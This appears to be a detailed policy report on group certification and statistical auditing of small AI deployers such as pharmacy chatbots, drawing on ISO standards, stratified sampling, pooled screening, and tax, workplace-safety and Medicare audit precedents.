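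The general rules allow a certifier to sample sites that carry out the same activity in different places, as long as it has a sampling programme and records its reasons. Sampling is not appropriate if the sites do different things. The contents list for the final draft of 42006, published with ISO (2025), includes a clause headed "Multi-site sampling". But NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board that merges the general rules with 42006, has only the general rule under that heading. This suggests that 42006 adds nothing specific to AI here, so the IAF's square-root rule would apply. The Irish certifier NSAI has applicants list each permanent, temporary and virtual site on its *Request For Quotation Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, so one application can cover several sites.

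Under the IAF document, sites can belong to different legal entities, provided that each has a legal or contractual link to a head office with real authority over it. But certifiers may not use the document where one independent organisation, such as a consultancy, gathers other independent organisations under a single management system. This exclusion would probably cover a thousand pharmacies that merely buy the same chatbot.

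The rules for franchises are less clear. The IAF gives a chain of franchise stores as an example of where sampling may be appropriate, while GUTcert, a German certifier, tells applicants that franchising companies generally do not qualify. Both positions can hold if eligibility depends on the contract. A franchisor has the authority of a head office if it can inspect every shop's chatbot and order changes, but not if it only licenses its name.

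The IAF counts a shared online working environment as one virtual site when it calculates audit time. A certifier could apply this rule to a chatbot platform and treat the system behind a thousand differently configured products as one site. An auditor of deployers should therefore count configurations rather than sites.

Even a correctly sampled certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 would cover only the management system. NABCB's checklist repeats the general rule that such an audit is not a legal compliance audit. Under the checklist's AI-specific objectives, the auditor establishes whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls it needs and whether it has met its own objectives. The platform could pass because it has a sound procedure for reviewing risks, even if some of its customers have switched off their filters.

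### Who could be the manager for AI deployers

The obvious manager for a farm group is usually the cooperative, because it already buys the crop. A group of AI deployers has several possible managers, each with a different weakness.

| Candidate | Control over members' settings | Information | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can suspend an account or withdraw a model, but cannot operate a filter on the deployer's own system | Sees requests and instructions, but often not the customers of resellers | Earns money from every deployer's use |
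| Software platform | Can lock safeguards in its product and change its template | Sees the settings of all its customers | Customers who dislike a filter may move to a competitor, and the fault may lie in the platform's own template |
| Franchisor | Can prescribe tools by contract and end the franchise | Knows the shops and staff, but may lack technical expertise | Collects fees from members' sales, though a scandal would damage its brand |
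| Managed-service firm, which runs computer systems for small clients | Can change the settings directly | Knows in detail what it installed, and little about tools the client bought elsewhere | Would be checking its own work for a client who pays it |
| Insurer | Can set conditions and prices, or refuse cover | Has application forms and claims | Loses money when members cause insured harm, but has little interest in uninsured harm |

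For most small deployers, the platform has the best combination of control and information. It can check every pharmacy's filter setting daily and lock the filter on. To do the same, a provider would first have to persuade its customers to report their settings. Internal tools that a firm builds directly on the provider's model may have no platform, in which case the nearest substitute would be the provider or a managed-service firm.

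Checking that a pharmacist reads the doubtful conversations requires a visit. A franchisor or a pharmacists' association could do this during visits it already makes. Two managers might therefore share the work, one checking the software and the other the people, but the certificate would have to name one of them as responsible for the result. Otherwise, if a chatbot's filter was on but nobody read its doubtful conversations, each manager could blame the other.

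A platform's conflict of interest also affects the outside audit, because the manager usually chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 removes one reason for leniency by forbidding certifiers to sell their clients advice on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, but certifiers still want repeat business from those clients.

### Insurers and certificates for AI agents

An insurer could assess deployers as a group by selling a platform one policy that covers all the deployers using it. The insurer would then have to set conditions for the whole group, inspect a sample of members and price the risk that one faulty template harms the customers of a thousand pharmacies at once. Insurers try to avoid such linked losses because, when every member is hit, there are no unaffected members whose premiums can pay for the losses.

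AI insurance products on the market by 2025 relied on assessments of one client or system at a time. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, combined insurance with AIUC-1, a standard against which auditors test a company's AI agent. Armilla, which offered cover through the Lloyd's insurance market, also evaluated the client's own AI system. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, came closer to group cover by insuring the performance guarantees an AI supplier gives its customers. One assessment of the supplier's model then supports insurance for many buyers, but the insurance covers only the model performing worse than promised, and the assessment does not include how each buyer has set the product up.

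Ordinary business insurance is less useful to an auditor. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for them. A small firm with such an exclusion cannot claim for harm caused by its chatbot, so its insurer has little reason to ask about it.

### How well group schemes catch violations

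To measure what a group scheme misses, researchers would have to inspect members independently and compare the results with the manager's records. Many studies of small farms instead test whether certified farms do better than similar uncertified farms. *Is voluntary certification of tropical agricultural commodities achieving sustainability goals for small-scale producers?* (DeFries, Fanzo and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 24 cases with a suitable comparison. On average, certification was associated with better results on 34% of the measures, worse results on 8% and no significant difference on 58%.

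A result of "no difference" could mean that certified farmers broke the rules and nobody noticed, that the rules required little beyond normal practice, or that the studies were too small to detect an improvement. The review therefore gives reason to doubt that a group certificate guarantees better conduct, but it does not show how often violations are detected.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) provides stronger evidence on what happens when the inspected party pays the inspector. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random subset of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These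 auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their emissions.

The plants were individual factories, not members of a group. The experiment also changed several things at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them. The arrangement would still be easy to apply to AI deployers. All platforms could pay into a fund that assigns certifiers at random and pays a second certifier to repeat a few inspections. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to repeat than pollution readings, so the second certifier would need the same questions and grading rules as the first.

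British financial regulation offers a closer parallel to a manager with thousands of independent members. A small firm can sell financial products as the "appointed representative" of an authorised firm, the principal, which is responsible for its conduct. In *Improving the Appointed Representatives Regime*, the Financial Conduct Authority (2021) reported that principals generated on average 50% to 400% more complaints and supervisory cases than other authorised firms. This is what one would expect if principals take on more members than they can supervise, though the difference could also arise because principals are larger or sell riskier products. The regulator proposed tighter rules.

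The main argument for group schemes is that most small members would otherwise have no certificate. Meinshausen, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *Group Certification*, estimated that 2.6 million farmers belonged to about 5,900 organic groups, around 80% of the world's organic producers. Individual certification would be too expensive and complicated for most of them. Small deployers are in a similar position. If a five-day inspection cost €4,000, it would exceed the EU's threshold of 2% of turnover for any firm with a turnover below €200,000.

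Group certification shifts the work of checking 10,000 members to the group's manager, who may be able to do it more cheaply. A cooperative can employ local people who know the farms, and a platform can automate the checks. If the manager had to inspect each deployer by hand, group certification would save almost nothing. It therefore makes the most sense where the safeguards that matter are settings the manager can read remotely.

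The case against group schemes is that a certificate can lend a bad member the reputation of the good ones, and that the manager may prefer not to know about faults. The IAF's rule makes the second problem worse, because any serious fault still open at the time of the decision blocks the certificate for everyone. If 0.4% of deployers are dangerous, a manager who checked 10,000 of them thoroughly would nearly always find some. A manager who checked carelessly would have nothing to report, and there is a 67% chance that 100 random outside visits would also find nothing. The organic rule puts the group's certificate at risk when the manager fails to detect or deal with breaches, which gives a careful manager a better chance of keeping it. This works only if the outside body can find out what the manager missed, and planted faults are again better for that than more random visits.

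## Finding the dangerous deployments inside the group

Neither a group manager nor an outside auditor can find rare dangerous deployments by measuring the group's average quality. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, 9,960 sound deployments average 90 and 40 dangerous ones average 40. The dangerous deployments lower the group average by only 0.2 points, to 89.8. An auditor who estimates that average from 400 random deployments has a margin of error of about half a point, which is larger than the drop. The average correctly describes a typical pharmacy chatbot, but it doesn't help customers of the one whose dose filter is off.

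To find the 40, the auditor first sorts deployers by stakes. It then inspects all of the top tier, or as much of it as the budget allows, and uses tests that take little effort to pick out suspects among the rest. It also reserves some inspections for deployers drawn at random from every tier, including the one that looks safest.

### Sorting by what a wrong answer can do

A risk tier is a stratum (a part of the population that the auditor samples separately) whose uses carry similar stakes. A shop's chatbot that tells parents how much medicine to give a child belongs in the top tier even if the shop is listed as "retail" in its records.

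The auditor can then use evidence about safeguards to rank the deployers within each tier. If a platform's records list the pharmacies that have switched off their filters, the auditor should visit those first.

The running example has two tiers, the 500 flagged deployers and the other 9,500. The auditor could inspect 300 randomly chosen deployers from the first tier and 100 from the second. The average audit would then find 18 of the 30 dangerous deployments in the flagged tier. The other tier contains ten, and the average number found there would be 0.1, so about nine audits in ten would find none of them.

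If the 100 deployments inspected in the lower tier are all clean, the upper confidence bound still allows about 280 dangerous deployments among the 9,500. The inspections therefore cannot show that the lower tier is safe, but they can reveal serious errors in the sorting. If the lower tier contained 300 dangerous deployments, the auditor would have a 96% chance of inspecting at least one of them.

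Sorting the flagged deployers further helps the auditor find more dangerous deployments with the same number of inspections. Suppose 200 of the 500 flagged deployers advise consumers directly, with no employee in between, and 24 of the 30 dangerous ones are among them, though the auditor doesn't know that. If the auditor inspects all 200, 100 of the other 300 flagged deployers, and 100 unflagged ones, they find about 26 dangerous deployments. Without the extra sorting, they find 18 with the same 400 inspections.

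### Weighting the results back to the population

The 300 and 100 inspections together find about 18 dangerous deployments in 400, a rate of 4.5%. That is eleven times the true rate, because the auditor looked hardest where the danger was densest. To estimate the total, the auditor multiplies the rate in each tier by the size of that tier and adds the results:

estimated total = 500 × (18 ÷ 300) + 9,500 × (0 ÷ 100) = 30.

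Each inspected deployer in the flagged tier represents 1.7 deployers, and each one in the lower tier represents 95. Finding one dangerous deployment among the 100 inspected in the lower tier would therefore raise the estimate from 30 to 125. Estimates would average 40, the true number, over many audits, but a single audit would usually give a figure near 30 or 125.

An unweighted average of inspection results can stay wrong however many inspections are done. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study how to choose the best of several configurations of a service when a language model scores every case and people check only some of them. They prove this can happen when people check the cases where the score looks doubtful, because the reason for checking a case also predicts its outcome. They correct for this by dividing each result by the probability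 that someone would check that case. This works only if every case has some chance of being checked, so they keep a routine review rate above zero.

Sorting deployments inaccurately need not bias the estimate. Choi and colleagues sorted a model's exam answers by its stated confidence, which was often a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Their estimates of overall accuracy were still right on average, because they sampled at random within each confidence band and weighted by its size. An auditor who uses the same method but files some clinics under "retail" loses precision but does not bias the result.

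### Neyman allocation and the comparison of designs

An auditor who mainly wants an accurate total can calculate the best split between tiers. The method carries the name of the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and gives each tier inspections in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its members vary:

inspections in a tier = total inspections × Nσ ÷ (sum of Nσ over all tiers),

where N is the number of deployers in the tier and σ = √[p × (1 − p)] for a tier in which a share p is dangerous. For the flagged tier, Nσ is 500 × 0.237 = 119. For the others it is 9,500 × 0.032 = 308. The flagged tier therefore gets 28% of the 400 inspections, or 111, and the other tier gets 289.

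The formula assigns most inspectors to the safer tier because that tier is 19 times larger, so a small error in its estimated rate causes a large error in the estimated total. The typical error in the table is the standard error of the estimated total. The true total is 40.

| Design | Flagged / other inspections | Dangerous found on average | Typical error in the estimated total | Most that could remain among the others if none turns up there |
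|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 20 / 380 | 1.6 | 31 | About 73 |
| Neyman allocation | 111 / 289 | 7.0 | 20 | About 96 |
| Equal split | 200 / 200 | 12.2 | 23 | About 140 |
| Search with a random share | 300 / 100 | 18.1 | 31 | About 280 |
| Flagged tier only | 400 / 0 | 24 | No estimate | No limit |
| Whole flagged tier, 100 over budget | 500 / 0 | 30 | No estimate | No limit |

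The 300/100 split estimates the total about as precisely as a simple random sample and finds eleven times as many dangerous deployments, so an auditor who can sort the population has little reason to draw a simple random sample. The choice between the next two rows is harder. Moving 100 inspections from the flagged tier to the others finds about six fewer dangerous deployments but halves the number that could remain unnoticed in the lower tier. An auditor working for a provider that will suspend dangerous customers should probably choose the row that finds more.

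Neyman allocation depends on rates that the auditor does not know beforehand. The auditor can estimate them from a pilot or an earlier audit, but an auditor who assumes that the lower tier is perfectly safe would give it no inspections and never discover the mistake. A fixed minimum number of inspections for every tier prevents this.

Precise rates may not matter much. Choi and colleagues simulated audits with 200 human checks on a model that answered about four in five questions correctly. Splitting the checks equally among confidence bands gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Allocating them in proportion to band size reduced it to 2.46, and Neyman allocation, using true rates that no auditor would have, reduced it only to 2.41. But in the running example, proportional allocation would do worse, with a typical error of 30 deployments instead of 20, because the danger is so unevenly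 spread.

### Screening the lower tier cheaply

Random inspections in the lower tier find almost no dangerous deployments. A two-step screen that runs a cheap test on all 9,500 deployers and inspects only those that fail does better. The test might be a dozen questions to a public chatbot or a query on a platform's settings records. If it catches eight of the ten dangerous deployments, its value depends on how often it wrongly fails safe ones.

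| Sound deployers that fail the test | Deployers that fail in total | Dangerous among them | Found by 100 inspections of those that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 103 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 5% | 482 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 957 | 8 | 0.8 |

Even the worst of these tests finds eight times as many dangerous deployments per inspection as a random draw. But if the auditor inspected only the deployers that failed the test, it would learn nothing about those that passed, so part of the budget should still go to a random draw among them. If 50 are drawn and all are clean, the upper bound on the dangerous share is 5.8%, or about 500 deployments, so the draw guards only against a very large error in the test. It can't show whether the test works, because even if the test had missed all ten dangerous deployments, 50 random inspections would find one only about 5% of the time. Planted accounts with known faults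 would show much better how well the test works, and they can also be used to check a group manager.

The auditor should put deployers that the test cannot reach, such as firms with an internal tool for sorting job applications, in a separate tier. Otherwise the auditor may count them as having passed.

### One query for sixteen deployers

Pooled screening reduces the number of tests further when most members of the group are safe. Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 for detecting syphilis in American army recruits. A laboratory mixes blood from several recruits and tests the mixture once. A negative result clears all of them, so the laboratory tests each recruit separately only if the result is positive.

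With a share p of bad members and pools of k members, the expected number of tests per member is

1 ÷ k + 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The formula's first term is each member's share of the pool test, and the rest is the probability that the pool is positive and everyone in it needs a second test. Suppose one test, a query on the joint traffic of 16 deployers, reveals whether any of them is dangerous. If 0.4% of deployers are dangerous, the formula gives 0.0625 + 0.0621 = 0.125 tests per deployer, or about 1,250 for the whole population. The auditor runs 625 pool tests, of which about 39 are positive, and those lead to about 620 individual tests. This finds all 40 dangerous deployments, whereas testing every deployer separately would take 10,000 tests.

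Sorting deployments into a flagged tier and an unflagged tier before pooling saves more queries. With pools of five in the flagged tier and pools of 31 in the other, the total falls to about 845 queries. Pooling customers of the same platform together also helps, because dangerous deployments that share a cause then end up in the same pools. Pooling stops saving queries once about 31% of deployments are dangerous.

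Pooling can miss a fault at a single deployer because traffic from the other 15 dilutes the signal, so many faults would not make the whole pool look bad, as the method above requires. Suppose software marks 1% of conversations as suspicious at a sound deployer and 5% at a dangerous one. In a pool of 16 with equal traffic, one dangerous deployer raises the rate from 1% to 1.25%. To detect that difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor needs about 10,600 conversations from the pool. Testing the 16 separately would take roughly 80 conversations each, or about 1,300 in total, so pooling takes about eight times as many. If the dangerous deployer is a small pharmacy pooled with a large retailer, its signal practically disappears.

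Errors also accumulate across the two steps. If the pool query and the individual query each catch 90% of dangerous deployments, the audit finds only 81% of them, or about 32 of the 40. If 5% of clean pools give a false alarm, the auditor has to make about 470 more individual queries.

Pooling therefore suits a sign that sound deployers never produce, such as an answer containing the exact text of a withdrawn leaflet, and a test that costs more with each query. It saves nothing if software can check each account separately at almost no cost, as it can with a filter switch in a platform's database. No one appears to have published a trial of pooled screening on the traffic of AI deployers.

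### Tax audits that find evasion and measure it

Tax authorities want to collect unpaid tax and to know how much goes unpaid, aims that match this auditor's. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has traditionally used separate audits for each. It examines a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate the total unpaid, and chooses most other audits by predicted under-reporting.

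In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve both aims. They used the random research audits of 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew, as a stand-in for the taxpaying public. Each year, a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns using 500 items from each return. It received the results a year late, so it had to choose at random for the first two years. They repeated the simulation on 20 subsets of the data.

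| How the program chose the 600 | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimated average | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted under-reporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted, plus a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
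| At random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The second method found the most money, but it used its own model to estimate the average for the uninspected returns, and that estimate was biased. Choosing about 10% of the audited returns at random reduced the bias by more than half. Henderson and colleagues designed the last method, which groups returns by predicted risk, gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection, and weights each result by the inverse of that chance. It found almost as much money as the second method, with practically no bias.

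However, estimates from the last method varied about twice as much between runs as those from a purely random sample. A second setting of the method reduced the spread to 24.5% but yielded $1 million less over the period. An auditor who must publish a rate every year might accept that loss, because a method that is right on average but 31% off in a typical year will produce alarming changes that are only noise.

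The simulation supports giving everyone a known but unequal chance of being audited, but it is weaker evidence of how well a program would choose AI deployers. Nearly half of the randomly chosen tax returns needed a correction of at least $200, so 600 random audits gave the program about 280 examples of under-reporting to learn from. Auditing a random 400 of the 10,000 deployers would find only one or two dangerous deployments. That is too few to train a program, so in the first years the auditor will have to sort deployers by judgement.

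### Workplace inspections and the plants of Gujarat

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces to reduce injuries, so its results are evidence of what targeted inspections achieve as well as what they find. From 1999 to 2014, it ranked workplaces by the injury rates employers reported. Each year it put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Many local offices could not visit every workplace on their lists, so software randomly picked which ones to inspect.

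*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that lottery as an experiment. It compared 6,977 cases in which the software had assigned a workplace to inspection with 9,164 in which it had not, from the lists of 2001 to 2010. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% fall. The paper then used machine-learning models trained on the data to estimate what other ways of choosing workplaces would have achieved with the same number of inspections. Choosing the workplaces where the models predicted that a visit would prevent the most injuries would have averted up to twice as many. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well.

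In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers explain that a workplace with a bad record may not be the most hazardous one today, or the one that will improve most after a visit. Similarly, deployers that failed last year may have fixed their settings since, so a current record showing that the filter is off is a better reason to visit than an old complaint.

Other results make the 9% estimate less certain. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, reports that in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, being on the inspection list reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. The p-value was 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's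 Site-Specific Targeting Program*, found no statistically significant effects of the same programme. The estimate that better targeting doubles the benefit was calculated from past data, and nobody has tested it by assigning inspections under the new rule. The lottery included only workplaces that had reported injury rates several times the private-sector average, so the study compares ways of choosing among those workplaces.

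*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants, but the extra visits had to go to plants chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

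The researchers used the experiment to build a model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the model's simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The factor of three depends on the model being right, but the experiment directly showed the weak effect of the extra random visits. The regulator did this well with poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

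An inspector who has visited plants for years knows things about them that are not on any list, but an auditor of AI deployers starts without that experience. Platform staff who handle support calls may have the most similar knowledge, and asking them which customers worry them would take little effort.

### When deployers choose their own tier

If deployers are sorted by what they declare, dangerous ones can end up in the tier that is rarely inspected, and some will put themselves there deliberately. Under the 300/100 split, a flagged deployer has a 60% chance of inspection and any other has about a 1% chance. Declaring "retail" instead of "health" therefore makes an inspection about 57 times less likely.

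Suppose that 60 of the 500 flagged deployers, including 15 dangerous ones, change their declared category and leave the flagged tier before the next audit. The tier now has 440 members, 15 of them dangerous. Inspecting 300 of them finds about ten dangerous deployments, down from 18. The rate in the flagged tier drops from 6% to 3.4%, and the auditor might report an improvement although nobody has fixed anything.

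A change of category is itself a useful signal. An auditor who keeps last year's list can inspect all 60 movers as a separate tier and find 15 dangerous deployments. If 240 of the remaining inspections go to the flagged tier and 100 to the others, the auditor finds about 23 in total, more than the original plan found before anyone moved.

OSHA has the same difficulty, because it ranks workplaces by injuries that employers report. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, argued that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many compliant firms and misses dangerous firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet hurt anyone badly. Firms of this last kind matter when auditing AI deployers, since a pharmacy with its dose filter off may have a clean record only because no customer has yet followed a wrong answer.

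OSHA inspects some of the workplaces that look safest on paper. Its 2025 targeting directive, *CPL 02 01 067*, sets up separate lists of workplaces that reported low injury and illness rates and workplaces that sent no data. HIPAA Journal reports that the agency picks from both lists at random. According to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, OSHA visits workplaces with rates far below their industry's average to check that the data are accurate. An auditor can copy this by inspecting some of the deployers that declared low stakes and some of those that never returned the form.

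Employers' reports may nonetheless be fairly reliable. Johnson and colleagues note that OSHA compared a random sample of them with the injury logs that employers must keep, found few employers that had misreported, and fined those. But smaller employers are less likely to report injuries at all. An auditor should expect AI deployers' declarations to be less reliable, because most deployers are small and they don't have to keep a log that the auditor could check.

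OSHA also made its tiers harder to avoid by changing the cut-offs between the lists each year and not telling workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived. An auditor can likewise keep the exact tier boundaries secret and assign categories from traffic or sector records that the deployer does not control.

Some deployers will leave the list by switching to another provider or running a downloaded model, and reallocating inspections cannot reach them. The auditor can still report how many flagged deployers left between the announcement of the audit and the draw.

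### Complaints, incident reports and whistleblowers

A complaint is weak evidence but can still justify an inspection. Suppose that within a year, one in ten dangerous deployments and one in 200 sound ones attract a complaint. About five of the flagged deployers would then have a complaint, and three of those would be dangerous. About 48 of the others would have a complaint, and one of those would be dangerous. Inspecting all of these would find four dangerous deployments, far more than the same number of random inspections would. A lack of complaints is very weak evidence that a deployment is safe, because 36 of the 40 dangerous deployments would have none.

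The actual rates could be much lower. People rarely know that a product's settings are at fault, as the two complaints in two years about New York's hiring law suggest. Popular products also attract more complaints than obscure ones with the same fault, so the auditor should compare the number of complaints and users where it can.

Deployers identified through complaints are not a representative sample of the group. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that many workplace inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so the inspected workplaces may differ systematically from the rest. The auditor should put all deployers that received complaints before the sample was drawn into a separate tier and inspect every one. Each dangerous deployment found in that tier adds only one to the estimated total, because it does not represent any other deployer. If a complaint arrives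 after the draw, the auditor should still follow it up, but include the result in the estimate only if the deployer was already in the sample.

An incident report about one deployer can reveal a problem at others. If one pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a customer, the auditor should ask the platform which other pharmacies have the same safeguard settings, because the cause may be a shared template. Inspecting a few of them would show whether the fault is limited to the first pharmacy.

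Employees can report what neither traffic nor outside tests reveal, for example that the pharmacist stopped reading the doubtful conversations in March. The auditor should treat such a tip as a reason to inspect, not as a finding, since the employee may be mistaken or have a grievance. A visit soon after a tip can expose the person who gave it. If the auditor also inspects some deployers at random in every tier, and says so publicly, an employer cannot infer from a visit that someone reported a problem.

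## Acting on the results and keeping them current

When the inspections end, the auditor has a list of deployers that failed and an estimate for those that were not inspected. The trigger for each response, like the group's limit, has to be set before the first inspection.

### What should trigger each response

An average audit with the 300/100 split finds 18 dangerous deployments, all of them flagged.

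| Response | Trigger | In this audit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the failing deployer | One confirmed dangerous deployment | All 18 fix the fault or switch the product off, and the auditor inspects them again |
| Search similar deployers | The cause is something other deployers share, such as a settings page that leaves the dose filter off by default | The platform lists every customer with the same safeguard settings |
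| Widen the sample | A dangerous deployment in a tier the auditor had treated as safe | Not triggered, because the 100 unflagged deployers all passed |
| Suspend a stratum | Even the lowest rate compatible with the sample exceeds a limit set in advance, and nobody can fix or check the members quickly | Triggered if the limit for the flagged tier is 4% or lower |
| Refuse a group verdict | The upper confidence bound exceeds the group's limit, the list has large gaps, or the manager's records are false | Triggered under a 1% limit, because 100 clean inspections still allow about 280 dangerous deployments among the 9,500 |

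The auditor should inspect all 18 again after the repairs, because a pharmacy that reports a repaired filter has only made another unchecked declaration.

An auditor can misuse a wider sample by adding inspections until the result looks acceptable. For example, a plan that allows no failures in 299 inspections passes a group with 1% dangerous deployers 5% of the time. If the auditor switches to a larger plan, which allows one failure in 473, whenever the first sample contains one failure, the group's overall chance of passing rises to 7.6%. The auditor can avoid this by writing both stages into the plan beforehand and making each slightly stricter.

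Suspending the 200 flagged, uninspected deployers would stop about 12 dangerous products and 188 sound ones. It would be fairer to give all 200 two weeks to prove that their safeguards work and suspend those that can't.

Suspension also has a cost for a product's users. deVadoss measures this cost in units of the harm that one failure causes. By his reasoning, suspension is worthwhile when

product's failure rate − replacement's failure rate > cost of the replacement per conversation.

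If a pharmacy chatbot answers 5% of medicine questions dangerously and pharmacists on the telephone answer 1% dangerously, suspending the chatbot is worthwhile unless the cost of a call exceeds 4% of the harm from a dangerous answer. In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. Withdrawing the system when a monitor raised an alarm cut failures from about 220 to 41. But if each replacement task added a loss equal to 0.2 of a failure, the total loss was higher than if the system had kept running, which a regulator who counted only failures would miss.

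### Charging for claims that nobody examined

An auditor might also want to penalise a platform for faults in products that nobody inspected. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, does something similar with clinics and other healthcare suppliers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, uses contractors to look for overpayments.

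A contractor draws a random sample of a clinic's paid claims, reads the medical records and calculates how much Medicare overpaid on each. It then extrapolates the average overpayment to all the claims from which it drew the sample. Under CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), the contractor should usually demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, which is probably less than the clinic owes.

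Suppose a clinic has 2,000 paid claims, and the contractor finds an average overpayment of $50 in a sample of 100, with a standard deviation of $80. The estimated total overpayment is 2,000 × $50 = $100,000. The standard error of the average is $80 ÷ √100 = $8, so the lower limit for the total is 2,000 × ($50 − 1.28 × $8), or about $80,000. In a real case published by HHS, the government department that includes CMS, a contractor rejected or downgraded 227 of 235 billed items in about sixty claims and demanded $211,218 after extrapolating.

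Under the law quoted in *Gentiva Healthcare Corporation v. Sebelius*, contractors can extrapolate only if there is a "sustained or high level of payment error" or if documented education has failed to correct the problem. In 2019, CMS gave an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review as an example of a high level. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) replaced that example with a high error rate compared with similar providers. The 2023 text also caps the demand at what Medicare originally paid, limits the estimate to claims on the list that was sampled, and states that the interval may not always achieve 90% confidence.

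Providers still object to repaying claims that nobody reviewed. According to JD Supra's *Third Circuit Holds Judicial Review of Extrapolated Overpayment Determinations is Precluded*, a provider, Balko, received an extrapolated demand for $857,109. Balko argued that the contractor had used the same sample to establish the high error rate and to calculate the amount. An administrative judge found too little documentation and ordered repayment of only the individual claims, but the Medicare Appeals Council reversed the decision on extrapolation. The federal appeals court then held that judges could not review the contractor's finding of a high error rate.

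Balko's statistical objection has some merit. Suppose a clinic makes errors in 45% of its claims, and a contractor extrapolates only if a sample of 30 shows an error rate of at least 50%. About 36% of samples would reach that threshold, and their average error rate would be 55%. Demanding only the lower limit of the estimate offsets some of this exaggeration. Drawing a fresh sample to set the repayment amount would remove it.

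The contractor also counts missing records as overpayments, which stops a clinic from hiding bad claims but penalises poor filing too. On appeal, the clinic has to show an error in the method that affected the amount. ICD10monitor's *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual*, which takes the providers' side, warns that demands can be large enough to bankrupt a provider. It also reports that experts brought in by providers' attorneys are "almost uniformly horrified" by the statistics.

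Medicare extrapolates from a clinic's examined claims to the same clinic's other claims, so the clinic pays for its own conduct. Penalising uninspected AI deployers would be harder to defend, because extrapolating from 300 deployers to 200 others would charge firms for other firms' faults. An auditor can more reasonably extrapolate from a sample of one deployer's conversations to the rest of its conversations, or charge a platform for a setting that it controls.

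The purpose of the estimate also determines which confidence limit the auditor should use. Suppose 10 of 100 randomly chosen pharmacies on a platform with 1,000 customers have the filter off. The best estimate for the whole platform is 100 pharmacies. The auditor should base a penalty on the lower limit, about 65, and a statement about public safety on the upper limit, about 160.

### How long a verdict lasts

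In *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026), the Royal Statistical Society argues that one-off approval is often weak oversight, partly because frequent updates change how models behave. It wants organisations that use AI to have a defined method for testing whether an updated or replacement model matches the old one before the new one goes live.

| Event | Deployers affected | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
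| The provider replaces the model version | Everyone on that version | The same questions, before and after the change, at a panel of deployers |
| The platform changes its template or filter | All its customers | A test of the shared safeguard and a few inspections |
| A deployer changes its instructions or safeguards | That deployer | Its own inspection |
| An incident or a credible tip | That deployer and any with the same settings | Targeted inspections |
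| The verdict reaches its expiry date | The whole group | A new random sample |

A model update can make every old verdict unreliable at once, so the auditor should arrange in advance a panel of products to test before and after an update. Suppose the auditor puts the same questions to 400 products both times, and 12 go from pass to fail while three go from fail to pass. If the update made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the auditor should suspend the group verdict until it has inspected a fresh sample.

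Settings changes affect one deployer at a time, but they accumulate. Suppose 400 clean random inspections give an upper bound of 0.75%, the group's limit is 1%, and one in 1,000 deployers becomes dangerous each month while none improves. The verdict would last

(limit − upper bound) ÷ monthly increase = (1% − 0.75%) ÷ 0.1% = 2.5 months.

The monthly rate is invented, and no published study appears to have measured how quickly deployers' settings deteriorate. An auditor can estimate the rate by re-inspecting some of the deployers that passed last year.

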